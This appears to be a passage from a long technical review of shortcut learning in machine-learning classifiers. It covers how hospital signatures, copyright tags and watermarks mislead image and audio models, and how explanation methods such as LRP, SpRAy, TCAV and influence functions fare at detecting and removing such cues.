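Filiot and colleagues also changed the foundation model, training ten models further and raising their average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2's index on Camelyon rose from 0.02 to 0.70. When software sorted its vectors into groups, these now matched the presence of a tumour (an agreement of 0.67) instead of the hospital (0.01). None of the five hospitals had supplied data for the extra training. The models also did better on most other tasks. The results varied between models, and the original Phikon reached only 0.24 on Camelyon. The researchers work for Waiv, a company that has released two of the improved models. Even in a model with a higher index, a linear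 probe might still find the hospital signature.

Developers may not need to remove the signature if they choose their training slides well. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models*, a study of sarcomas, varied the staining and scanning under controlled conditions. Several foundation models still performed well, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains.

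### One model in many products

A company that builds a cancer detector on a foundation model usually leaves the encoder unchanged, so the detector receives the same vectors, with the same hospital signature, as every other product that uses that encoder. Two such products can still make different errors and perform differently at a new hospital, even if neither company knows about the signature. This is because the signature is of little use to a classifier unless tumours were more common in its training data from some hospitals than from others.

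Developers also build foundation models from other foundation models. The image part of CONCHv1.5 started as a copy of UNI. In Grisi and colleagues' tests on Camelyon, CONCHv1.5 had an index of 0.77 and UNI had 0.11. The two models differ in more than one way, but the result suggests that further training can greatly weaken an inherited signature. A repair to a widely used encoder could benefit many products, though their developers would have to retrain their classifiers on the new vectors.

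Some of the people who measure this problem also have a commercial interest in it. Several PathoROB authors work for Aignostics, a Berlin company that sells pathology models, and de Jong joined it after the study of ten models. In January 2026 Aignostics (2026) announced Atlas 2, a foundation model with about two billion weights, and advertised its "best-in-class robustness". Alber and colleagues (2026) report in *Atlas 2* that they trained it on 5.5 million slides from three medical institutions. BIFOLD says that the model was explicitly meant to address the trade-offs PathoROB had exposed, and that PathoROB scores serve as evidence of its robustness. The company thus helped design a test that it uses to promote its product. The central finding does not depend on Aignostics, because Grisi and colleagues, who work at a Dutch university hospital, found hospital signatures in all 20 models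 they tested, which did not include Atlas 2.

These researchers knew which hospital each patch came from and found the signature by testing for the hospital's influence, not by looking at a heat map. A heat map would probably have helped little, as with the diffuse cues inside the lungs, because it would highlight a nucleus whether the classifier responded to its shape or its shade.

An intervention test is better suited to a cue of this kind. In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) simulate measured changes in the stain and record how a model's performance responds. This can link a loss of accuracy to a particular property of the stain, but only if someone already suspects the stain. The measures based on neighbours have a similar limit. Grisi and colleagues acknowledge that theirs needs a label for whatever might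 be misleading the model, so it cannot find a cue that nobody has recorded.

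## Horse photographs, copyright tags and the clustering of explanations

Unlike the tests for pathology models, a heat map does not require the cue to be labelled, so it could in principle reveal a cue that nobody suspects. The best-known evidence comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which describes a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag.

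### The tag in the corner

The team compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs and a long-standing benchmark for recognising 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network first trained on ImageNet, a far larger collection. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the edges and textures in several fixed areas of an image. The two scored almost the same on horses, with an average precision (a measure of how well a classifier ranks horse photographs above others) of 81.6 percent for the network and 80.5 percent for the older classifier.

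The network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where some photographs had a tag naming their source. About a fifth of the horse photographs came from the same horse-themed website and had such a tag, and nobody had noticed this in almost a decade.

The researchers then removed the tag from a picture of a horse. The older classifier no longer labelled it a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older classifier labelled it a horse. As with the text swap in the COVID-19 study, these edits showed that the tag itself affected the older classifier's output.

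The older classifier made this mistake partly because it kept separate numbers for each area of the image, which made a mark that always appeared in the same corner easy to use. It also relied on water to recognise boats, and it labelled a shipwreck on land an aeroplane. The network depended less on such cues, probably because it had already learned from ImageNet to recognise zebras and other horse-like animals.

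Researchers call this kind of mistake the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, the horse could not answer without seeing the questioner's face.

### Passing relevance back to the pixels

The heat maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a classifier's score among the pixels. A network calculates its score layer by layer, from the pixels to the output, and LRP works through the same layers in reverse. At each step it takes the relevance of a neuron (one of the network's small calculating units) and divides it among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions:

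relevance of *i* = sum over *j* of (contribution of *i* to *j* / total input to *j*) × relevance of *j*.

Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, a tag pixel and a horse pixel, and two neurons, A and B, between them and the output. Neuron A receives 3 from the tag pixel and 1 from the horse pixel, so its value is 4. Neuron B receives 2 from the horse pixel and nothing from the tag pixel, so its value is 2. The output is twice A's value plus B's value, or 10, so A has a relevance of 8 and B has a relevance of 2.

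| Relevance passed back from | To the tag pixel | To the horse pixel |
|---|---|---|
| A (8) | 8 × 3/4 = 6 | 8 × 1/4 = 2 |
| B (2) | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 4 |

The pixels' totals add up to the output of 10, and the copyright tag accounts for 60 percent of it. A real heat map shows this kind of total for every pixel.

Negative contributions make it harder to divide a neuron's relevance among its inputs. If a neuron receives 5 from one input and −4.9 from another, its total input is 0.1, and the formula gives the two inputs 50 and −49 times the neuron's relevance. One variant of LRP avoids these large values by adding a small number to the denominator, and another handles positive and negative contributions separately. Lapuschkin and colleagues used different variants for their two classifiers, so some of the difference between the heat maps may be due to the method.

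### Sorting the maps into groups

Inspecting heat maps one at a time is slow, and a small sample may miss the cue. If a fifth of the horse photographs have a copyright tag, a random sample of ten photographs will include no tagged ones about 11 percent of the time. If a cue appears in 1 percent of images, a random sample of fifty will miss it about 60 percent of the time.

To deal with this, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps into groups so that a person needs to inspect only a few from each. SpRAy computes a heat map for every image of a class, shrinks it to a coarse grid (20 by 20 in this study), and links it to the most similar maps. If a classifier uses the same cue in the same place in many images, their maps should form a group, with many links to each other and few to other maps.

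The number of groups comes from a table of the links, with a row and a column for each map. The diagonal contains the total strength of each map's links, and the other cells contain the strength of each link with a minus sign. Suppose there are four maps in two pairs, with a link of strength 1 within each pair and none between the pairs. The table's eigenvalues, a standard set of numbers that describe a matrix, are then 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros correspond to the two groups. If a link of strength 0.1 joins the pairs, the eigenvalues become roughly 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1, and the jump after the second value still indicates two groups.

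SpRAy found four groups among the older classifier's horse maps. One highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other parts of a showjumping course. The remaining two highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. Clustering the photographs themselves did not reveal the tag, because it grouped them by composition and colour.

SpRAy also found a problem in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they looked through its heat maps for all 20 classes. The heat maps for aeroplanes fell into distinct groups, one of which highlighted the borders of the image. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had made other images square by adding strips that repeated the pixels at the edge. For aeroplanes these strips were usually plain blue, and the network had learned to use them as a cue. Its output changed considerably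 when the researchers filled the strips differently.

This is stronger evidence for clustering than the horse tag, because people had inspected the maps and missed the cue. The cue also came from the researchers' image processing, so even a complete description of the original photographs would not have included it.

However, both cues stayed in roughly the same place. The tag formed two groups because its position on the grid depended on the shape of the photograph. A cue that could appear anywhere might be spread over so many groups that nobody would notice it.

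### Tags that stand out anyway

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) question whether the horse result shows that heat maps reveal what a classifier uses. A copyright tag has sharp edges and bright letters, so an explanation method might highlight it whether or not the classifier uses it.

To test this, they trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 photographs of each. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats. In another it appeared on half of each, and in a third on none. The networks trained on the first version used the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar photographs but 0.79 on photographs where the watermark no longer helped to predict the animal.

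The team then applied five attribution methods, including two variants of LRP, to the same test photographs. The methods typically gave a watermarked area about twice the average importance, whichever version of the data the network had trained on. The presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in importance, while whether it had been a useful cue during training explained only 2 to 3 percent. A simple edge-detecting filter, which doesn't use the network, produced similar maps.

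This does not overturn the horse result, because Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed it by removing and pasting the tag. Their neural network's map also didn't highlight the tag in the photograph where the older classifier's map did. Clark and colleagues tested only one type of network, and they ignored whether a pixel counted for or against a label. Using that information might have helped to separate the cases.

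Their finding affects how to interpret the groups that SpRAy produces. If many maps highlight a tag, that may mean only that many photographs have one, so someone still has to run an intervention test.

### From finding a cue to removing it

Researchers have since tried to use explanations to repair models as well as inspect them. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Finding and removing Clever Hans*, applied this approach to the datasets common in computer vision, whose millions of images may contain unnoticed flaws.

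In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) adapted such methods to images of skin lesions and the digestive tract, chest X-rays, and electrical recordings of the heart. In skin images, for example, plasters appear mostly next to harmless lesions, so a network can learn to treat a plaster as a sign that a lesion is harmless. It may then miss a melanoma beside one.

Clustering might turn up a few of these images, but a developer who wants to correct the network needs to find the rest. Pahde and colleagues therefore use the first few to work out how the network represents a plaster. At a chosen layer, the network turns each image into a vector, *a*₁ to *a*ₙ. The researchers calculate a second vector, *h*₁ to *h*ₙ, that captures how images with plasters differ from those without. Each image then gets

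bias score = *h*₁*a*₁ + *h*₂*a*₂ + … + *h*ₙ*a*ₙ.

A person checks the images with the highest scores and corrects any wrong labels, then the software recalculates *h*. Repeating these steps finds more plasters without searching the whole dataset. The team can also apply LRP to the bias score instead of the diagnosis, which produces a map of the plaster.

The researchers report that they found spurious cues in all four datasets, some already in the data and some they had added, and reduced their influence. They acknowledge that slight shifts in colour or brightness have no location for a map to show. A network may also use the same features to represent a cue, such as natural skin tone, and a sign of disease, such as the colours of a lesion. Removing the cue could then make the disease harder to detect.

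### Foundation models and automated descriptions

Kauffmann and colleagues, whose method exposed the text on COVID-19 X-rays, found that Clever Hans effects are also widespread in unsupervised learning, where models learn without labels. According to BIFOLD, they examined several commonly used image foundation models and found flaws that standard benchmarks do not detect. As in pathology, a flaw in a foundation model can carry over to every system built on it.

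Recent methods automate more of the search for recurring patterns. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, compare heat maps from three networks. The first is the one they want to check, the second predicts a possible shortcut such as a patient's sex, and the third learns the original task from data in which that attribute is roughly balanced. They subtract from the first two maps whatever the third can explain, then measure how well the remainders match. A close match suggests the first network uses areas associated with the shortcut.

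Clustering these comparisons revealed several patterns within a single dataset that an average map would have hidden. The team found such patterns in faces, birds, chest X-rays, tissue slides and skin lesions. The method shows where a known cue appears, but it cannot discover unknown shortcuts because people must say in advance which attribute might be one.

*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) describes a method for sound recordings that comes closer to discovering unknown cues. The method masks short stretches of a recording to find which ones most affect a classifier's output. Six audio-language models describe the most important tenth, and a language model then identifies descriptions that recur across 30 recordings of the same class but not in other classes. The method keeps a description only if at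 least three of the six models support it.

To test this, the researchers trained classifiers on recordings in which the target sound always came with another sound. They measured recall, averaged over the target and all other classes, with and without the extra sound.

| Target | Extra sound in training | Recall with it | Recall without it | Descriptions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | laughter, applause |
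| Bird | Wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Car | Male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | male speech, car engine |
| Liquid | Female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | speaking, water splashing |
| Dog | Clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

Recall fell significantly for the first four classifiers, so the researchers concluded that those four had learned a shortcut. The pipeline clearly identified three of the four shortcuts but described the fourth, wind, only as a "continuous sound". It correctly reported no clock for the dog classifier.

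The written descriptions spare people from interpreting hundreds of maps, but they can be wrong. The audio models apparently mistook a small dog's high-pitched noises for sneezing, and described some applause as an explosion. A person also has to decide which descriptions are suspicious. Someone who doesn't know that the classifier has to work without laughter might consider it a reasonable clue to applause.

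### When few examples lack the cue

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) is the most demanding test of SpRAy so far. Delzer and Bender examined whether explanations help to repair a model when data are scarce and the shortcut almost always works, as may happen in medicine.

They used five datasets. One contained artificial images of small squares, where the task was to tell dark squares from bright ones and the cue was the brightness of the background. Two used photographs of celebrities. In one, the network had to recognise smiles and the cue was the boldness of a watermark. In the other, it had to recognise blond hair and the cue was the person's sex. The fourth was Camelyon17, with tissue from two hospitals whose images differ in colour. The last contained 1,507 images of ovarian follicles, in which size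 was a misleading clue to maturity.

For each of the first four datasets, the researchers selected 1,000 images, half from each class. In the harder version, 98 percent of each class had the expected cue and 2 percent, or ten images, had the opposite one. Eight of those ten were for training and two for choosing the settings. A network trained on the squares correctly classified 97.5 percent of similar images but only 51.1 percent of a balanced test set, barely better than guessing.

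The researchers then used SpRAy to look for the exceptions. The counts below follow from the published group sizes and percentages.

| Dataset and cue | Class | True exceptions | Flagged by SpRAy | Correctly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background | Dark square | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Squares, background | Bright square | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Smiles, watermark | Not smiling | 10 | 30 | 6 |
| Smiles, watermark | Smiling | 10 | 12 | 7 |
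| Camelyon17, colour | Healthy | 10 | no usable groups | – |
| Camelyon17, colour | Tumour | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| Blond hair, sex | Both | 10 each | no usable groups | – |

SpRAy worked well for the simple squares, but with the watermarks, only six of the 30 unsmiling faces it flagged as exceptions were actually exceptions. This is surprising because the method's original success was in finding a tag on horse photographs. However, that tag was either present or absent, and four fifths of the horse photographs lacked it. Here every face had a watermark, which varied gradually from faint to bold, and there were very few exceptions to group.

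SpRAy partly succeeded with Camelyon17, even though the colour of a tissue image is a diffuse cue. This was possible because the researchers clustered relevance scores from inside the network instead of maps of the pixels. Internal features can separate cues that overlap in the image, but a person then has to work out what the images in a group have in common.

SpRAy sometimes found a different pattern from the one Delzer and Bender were looking for, and they counted these cases as failures. It grouped some Camelyon17 images by a black bar that appeared only in healthy tissue from one hospital, and it grouped the blond-hair photographs by background colour. The black bar could be a useful discovery for someone who wasn't looking for a particular cue, though it also hid the colour difference.

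The search took a lot of expert work. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers plotted the maps as points and outlined the clusters by hand. They also had to try many settings and different layers of the network. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue could have reproduced their best results.

### Repairing the models

Explanation-based methods generally repaired the networks better than the alternatives. Delzer and Bender tested two methods that use no explanations: deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the last layer on a small balanced set, and Group DRO, which gives more weight in training to groups with high error.

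Two of the explanation-based methods start by calculating how the network represents the cue, much as Pahde and colleagues do. P-ClArC then removes that part of the representation, while RR-ClArC retrains the network to be less sensitive to it. The third, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), alters each image until the network changes its answer. If an expert confirms that only the watermark has changed and the face still isn't smiling, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label, which supplies the missing examples where the watermark and label don't follow the usual pattern.

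The table shows average accuracy (in percent) across the four combinations of class and cue when the other four methods had the correct cue labels. The first four rows cover the harder versions of the datasets.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiles | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
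| Blond hair | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

An explanation-based method came first in eight of the nine comparisons, including those on the less unbalanced versions, and CFKD came first in six. The comparisons somewhat favour CFKD, which Bender helped to develop. In place of a human expert, CFKD used a network trained on balanced data, which a developer with a biased dataset would not have. DFR was disadvantaged because it had to reuse training images, although its inventors recommend separate ones.

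Most of these methods need labels showing which images contain the cue. When the researchers replaced the correct labels with labels from SpRAy, RR-ClArC's accuracy on smiles fell from 68.7 to 57.0 percent. On follicles it fell from 79.8 to 68.8 percent, which was worse than the uncorrected network. CFKD doesn't use these labels, but it depends on an expert who can recognise a misleading change.

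The horse photographs suited SpRAy unusually well. The tag stood out in the heat maps, most horse photographs lacked it, and anyone could see that a copyright notice has nothing to do with horses. A cluster of maps that highlighted large ovarian follicles would be harder to question, because mature follicles tend to be larger. The person inspecting it would have to know that the correct sign of maturity is the number of cell layers, not the size.

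## A controlled test of explanations on models trained to use a hospital tag

In most of the cases so far, the people reading the explanations already suspected a particular cue. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations also help someone who doesn't suspect one. They describe an engineer who receives a finished network that a hospital is about to start using to detect knee arthritis in X-rays. The network relies on a hospital tag that appears in some of the images, but the engineer doesn't know this and has to use explanations to find out whether the network is defective.

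### Planting the cue

To train networks with a known flaw, the researchers planted cues in hand X-rays from five stages of growth (infancy to after puberty), knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The cues were a tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Each cue marked a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only in the pre-puberty group.

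A network trained on such images might still ignore the cue, so the team measured its reliance with a "spurious score". They took images that lacked the cue and that the network did not assign to the cue's class, added the cue, and counted how often the network changed its answer to that class:

spurious score = images that switch to the cue's class / all images tested.

If 90 out of 100 untagged X-rays switch to "pre-puberty" when they get the tag, the score is 0.90. The researchers called a network reliant if its score for a cue was above 0.85, and normal only if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three cues.

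These thresholds make the test easier than many real cases. When a network scores above 0.85, the tag overrides almost everything else in the image. The pooled pneumonia network could still distinguish sick patients from healthy ones within each hospital.

The spurious score is an intervention test and needs no explanation method. An engineer who suspected the tag could paste it onto a few hundred X-rays and count how many of the model's answers change. Explanations would therefore be most useful to an engineer who doesn't suspect the tag.

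### Six ways to explain a network

Four of the methods the team tested are feature attributions based on gradients. A pixel's gradient is the rate at which the score for a class changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. If raising the brightness by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, the gradient is 3. The simplest method maps the size of each pixel's gradient. SmoothGrad averages the maps of 50 copies of the image, each with different random noise. Integrated Gradients gradually turns a black image into the real one, averages each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change in brightness. Guided Backpropagation works backwards through the network, as the ordinary gradient calculation does, but discards negative values as it goes.

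The fifth method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user chooses. For the hand X-rays, the concepts included the wrist, the two forearm bones and three sets of finger joints, and a radiologist marked them in example images. A simple classifier learns to separate the network's internal descriptions of these examples from its descriptions of other images. The classifier's weights, *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, form a vector that points in the direction in which a description changes as the concept becomes more prominent. TCAV combines them with the gradients of the class score, *g*₁ to *g*ₙ:

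sensitivity = *g*₁*c*₁ + *g*₂*c*₂ + … + *g*ₙ*c*ₙ.

With gradients of 2 and −1 and weights of 0.8 and 0.6, the sensitivity is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0. A positive sensitivity means more of the concept would raise the class score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive sensitivity.

Influence functions, the last method, rank the training images by their effect on a decision. They estimate how the network's error on a test image would change if one training image had counted slightly more during training:

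influence = −(gradient of the test error) × *H*⁻¹ × (gradient of the training image's error).

These gradients are taken with respect to the network's weights instead of the pixels, and *H* is a matrix that describes how the total error curves as the weights change. Two images strongly influence each other if they push the weights in similar directions. Such estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, so the team trained a simple linear model to imitate each network and calculated the influences for that model.

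### Results for the tag and the blur

To compare heat maps, the researchers used a standard measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images and is close to 0 for two random ones. They describe values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. They used it for three purposes:

- **Detection of a known cue** compares a reliant network's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high value means that the method finds the tag.
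- **Cause for concern** compares the maps that a reliant and a normal network produce for the same untagged image. A high value means that an engineer who has only such images is unlikely to notice a problem.
- **False alarm** compares the two networks' maps of the same tagged image. A high value means that a normal network looks as if it relied on the tag. A variant compares the normal network's map with the ideal map of the tag.

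The table shows the results for hand X-rays with the tag.

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of a known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, compared with ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

All four methods highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it. The first and last rows both give similarity to the ideal map, and they differ by only 0.09 to 0.21. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient even gave the normal network's maps a higher similarity (0.76) than the reliant network's (0.71). An engineer who sees a highlighted tag therefore can't conclude much about whether the network relies on it.

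Guided Backpropagation has the highest value in every row, which suggests that its maps look much the same whatever the network has learned, so its high detection score is less impressive than it seems.

None of the four methods worked for the blur, even when the researchers knew about it. Detection scores for the hand X-rays were between 0.13 and 0.21, and the highest score on any of the three image sets was 0.35.

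TCAV could detect the tag and the stripes if the user included them as concepts, but not the blur. It also gave few false alarms. When the researchers tested only the anatomical concepts, they found no significant difference between reliant and normal networks, though this doesn't prove there was none. A related method, which cuts images into segments and generates its own concepts, isolated the tag in only 25 percent of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

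Influence functions did better with the blur. For all three cues, when a test image had a cue that the network relied on, more of the top-ranked training images had it too. But the engineer has to choose a test image with the cue and then notice what the training images have in common. A common quality check, which counts how many of the top-ranked training images belong to the same class as the test image, could be misleading. The count went up when the network relied on a cue, because all the images with the cue were in one class.

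### Different maps and no clean network

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern figures that attributions do not reveal an unknown tag, but only the Guided Backpropagation result clearly supports this. The other three methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity on the researchers' own scale. The reliant and normal networks therefore produced quite different maps even for untagged X-rays, which should count in the methods' favour. For the blur, the same three methods scored even lower, from 0.24 to 0.29.

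However, the engineer in the story has only one network, so they have no second map to compare with the first. The map would have to look wrong by itself, and the measure doesn't test for that. None of the measures compares two normal networks with each other either, so there is no baseline. Networks that differ only in their random starting values can learn different rules, so their maps might also have a similarity of only 0.37.

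The measure also assumes that the engineer's images lack the tag. An engineer with X-rays from the original hospital would probably have some tagged ones, and the maps would highlight the tag. Sorting the maps with SpRAy, which the study did not test, might group these images. The engineer would still have to check whether the tag affected the network's answers.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) criticises the cause-for-concern measure because its values are hard to interpret. The measure gave 0.996 for heat maps of pure noise, which contain no information about a network. Adebayo and colleagues had found a similarity near zero between random images, so the value presumably depends on how each team prepared the maps.

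Cardozo and colleagues propose training a classifier to tell the two kinds of network apart. For each planted cue, they used simple pictures of shapes to train 100 networks that relied on the cue and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each. The table gives its accuracy on images that lacked the cue but belonged to the class the cue had marked. Random guessing would be right half the time.

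| Planted cue | Heat maps | Influential training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square in the corner | 83.7% | 93.7% | 64.5% |
| Stripe | 90.1% | 89.2% | 61.8% |
| Noise across the whole image | 85.7% | 88.4% | 65.0% |

Explanations can therefore contain evidence of a shortcut even when the image lacks the cue or the cue is diffuse, though accuracy with heat maps was only 59 to 69 percent for images from other classes. The researchers add that people often can't see this evidence. The classifier also had an advantage over any engineer because it had learned from 70 networks that all used the cue.

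### Two hundred users

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 participants to assess a network that identified dog breeds, with explanations from SmoothGrad, TCAV or influence functions, or with no explanation. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend the network for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told only a randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues. About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model before, and about a quarter had no experience with such models.

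| Median rating | Normal network, uninformed users | Normal network, informed users | Defective network, uninformed users | Defective network, informed users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without an explanation, uninformed users gave the defective network a median rating of 4. Each type of explanation lowered the median to 3, a statistically significant drop, but a rating of 3 does not count as rejecting the network. Informed users with TCAV were the only group to reject it.

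These ratings are somewhat more favourable to explanations than the paper's title suggests. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, uninformed users rated the defective network a point below the normal one, so they may have noticed something wrong. With influence functions, they gave both networks a 3, which looks more like general distrust of both. If a hospital investigated every network with a lukewarm rating, a 3 might be enough to prevent harm.

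But a one-point difference may not mean much. Informed users without an explanation gave the defective network a 4 and the normal one a 3, even though the normal one should have scored higher. In addition, the participants were judging a dog classifier, and only a later trial showed heat maps to clinicians.

People may also draw general conclusions from too few explanations. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, give an example from a network that judges whether a sentence is positive. In one sentence, the word "memorable" had an attribution of 0.48. A reader might expect every more positive word to have an attribution at least that high, but this was true only 3.1 percent of the time.

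### A mathematical limit

These experiments cover only particular networks and cues. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general result about attribution methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. A method is complete if its attributions account for the whole difference between the model's output for an input and its average output on a baseline, such as the training data:

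sum of attributions = output for this input − average output on the baseline.

When a model adds up a separate function of each feature, a linear method gives each feature the attribution that its function would get alone. SHAP, a widely used method, and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem doesn't cover the other five methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested.

Completeness has the drawback of making an attribution depend on the model's outputs for baseline inputs that may be very different from the one being explained. For example, suppose a model has one feature, the brightness of a tag. The baseline consists of three images with brightness 0, 5 and 10, and the user wants to know whether small changes in brightness would affect the output for the image at 5. Because there is only one feature, completeness alone determines the attribution, which is the output at 5 minus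 the average of the three baseline outputs.

| Model | Output at 0 | At 4 | At 5 | At 6 | At 10 | Baseline average | Attribution at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Model A ignores the tag and model B depends heavily on it, but both get an attribution of 0. Models A and C give the same output for any brightness between 4 and 6, yet their attributions differ.

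The general proof uses the same idea. Whatever a model does near an input, someone can construct another model that does the same there but has any attribution they like, by changing its behaviour further away. Two models can therefore differ in exactly the respect that the user wants to test and still have the same attribution. No rule for interpreting the attribution can tell them apart, so any such rule satisfies

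specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Here sensitivity is the lowest probability, across models that use the feature, that the rule flags the model. Specificity is the lowest probability, across models that don't use it, that the rule leaves the model unflagged. Deciding by coin toss gives 0.5 for both. A rule with a sensitivity of 0.9 can have a specificity of at most 0.1, which is no better than ignoring the attribution and flagging nine models out of ten at random.

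The theorem applies to any type of model flexible enough to behave one way near an input and quite differently elsewhere, as neural networks usually are. But it concerns the worst case, which ordinary training might rarely produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods, including the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did on the images. However, the image experiments treated each pixel as a separate feature, and changing one pixel is a poor substitute for removing a whole tag.

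Some ways of getting reliable answers remain despite the theorem. If the model is linear, attributions describe its behaviour exactly. The plain gradient is reliable for extremely small changes to the input, even in complicated models. People can also query the model directly with altered inputs.

Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many queries this takes for a model whose output can't change faster than its input. If changing one feature by up to 5 percent can move the output by more than 1 percent, their formula gives each random query a 40 percent chance of revealing it, so five queries have a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.6⁵). The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten pixels. Testing a suspected tag takes far fewer queries, because one altered copy of each image is enough.

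### Newer tests, some of them favourable

Clark and colleagues, who found similar false alarms in their watermark experiment, also tested lightness, a cue that covers the whole image. They trained networks to tell animals from vehicles after darkening half of the animal photographs and brightening half of the vehicle ones. The networks' AUC was 0.97 on similar photographs but 0.64 when lightness no longer helped. The team stored each photograph as separate values for hue, lightness and saturation so that attribution methods could score lightness separately. Most methods gave lightness a higher score in bright images and a lower one in dark images, whether or not the network had learned to use it. The exception was deconvolution, a method related to Guided Backpropagation, which gave lightness slightly more importance in both dark and bright images, but only if the network had trained on the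 misleading photographs.

A heat map may also look right because the developers trained the network to produce such maps. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three cues: a coloured square, a type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. They tried several ways to make networks rely on the clothing. Training that acted directly on the heat maps increased the average share of importance on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points, but improved average accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training that also used copies of the images showing only the clothing improved average accuracy by up to 4.8 points, but helped less against the colour cast, which affects the clothing too.

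Heat maps are more informative when there is a clean network for comparison. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) developed the three-network comparison in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. Later work extended it to find several shortcut patterns in one dataset. In one test, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and the shortcut cue was the patient's sex. Only 50 of the 10,000 training images went against the link between sex and disease.

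The researchers compared this network's maps with those of a network that predicted sex, after subtracting what a network trained on balanced data could explain. The correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network design and how they divided the image, and fell towards zero as they added more images that broke the link. A probe that predicted sex from the network's internal description of an image was much less informative. In one design, its AUC was 0.92 for the most biased network and 0.91 for the balanced one, although only the biased network had learned the shortcut.

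The method would not help the engineer, who has no particular cue in mind and no second network.

Other methods search for cues that no one has specified in advance. One uses sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many simpler features. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders have shown promise when the spurious cue is simple, but often fail on data unlike the training data.

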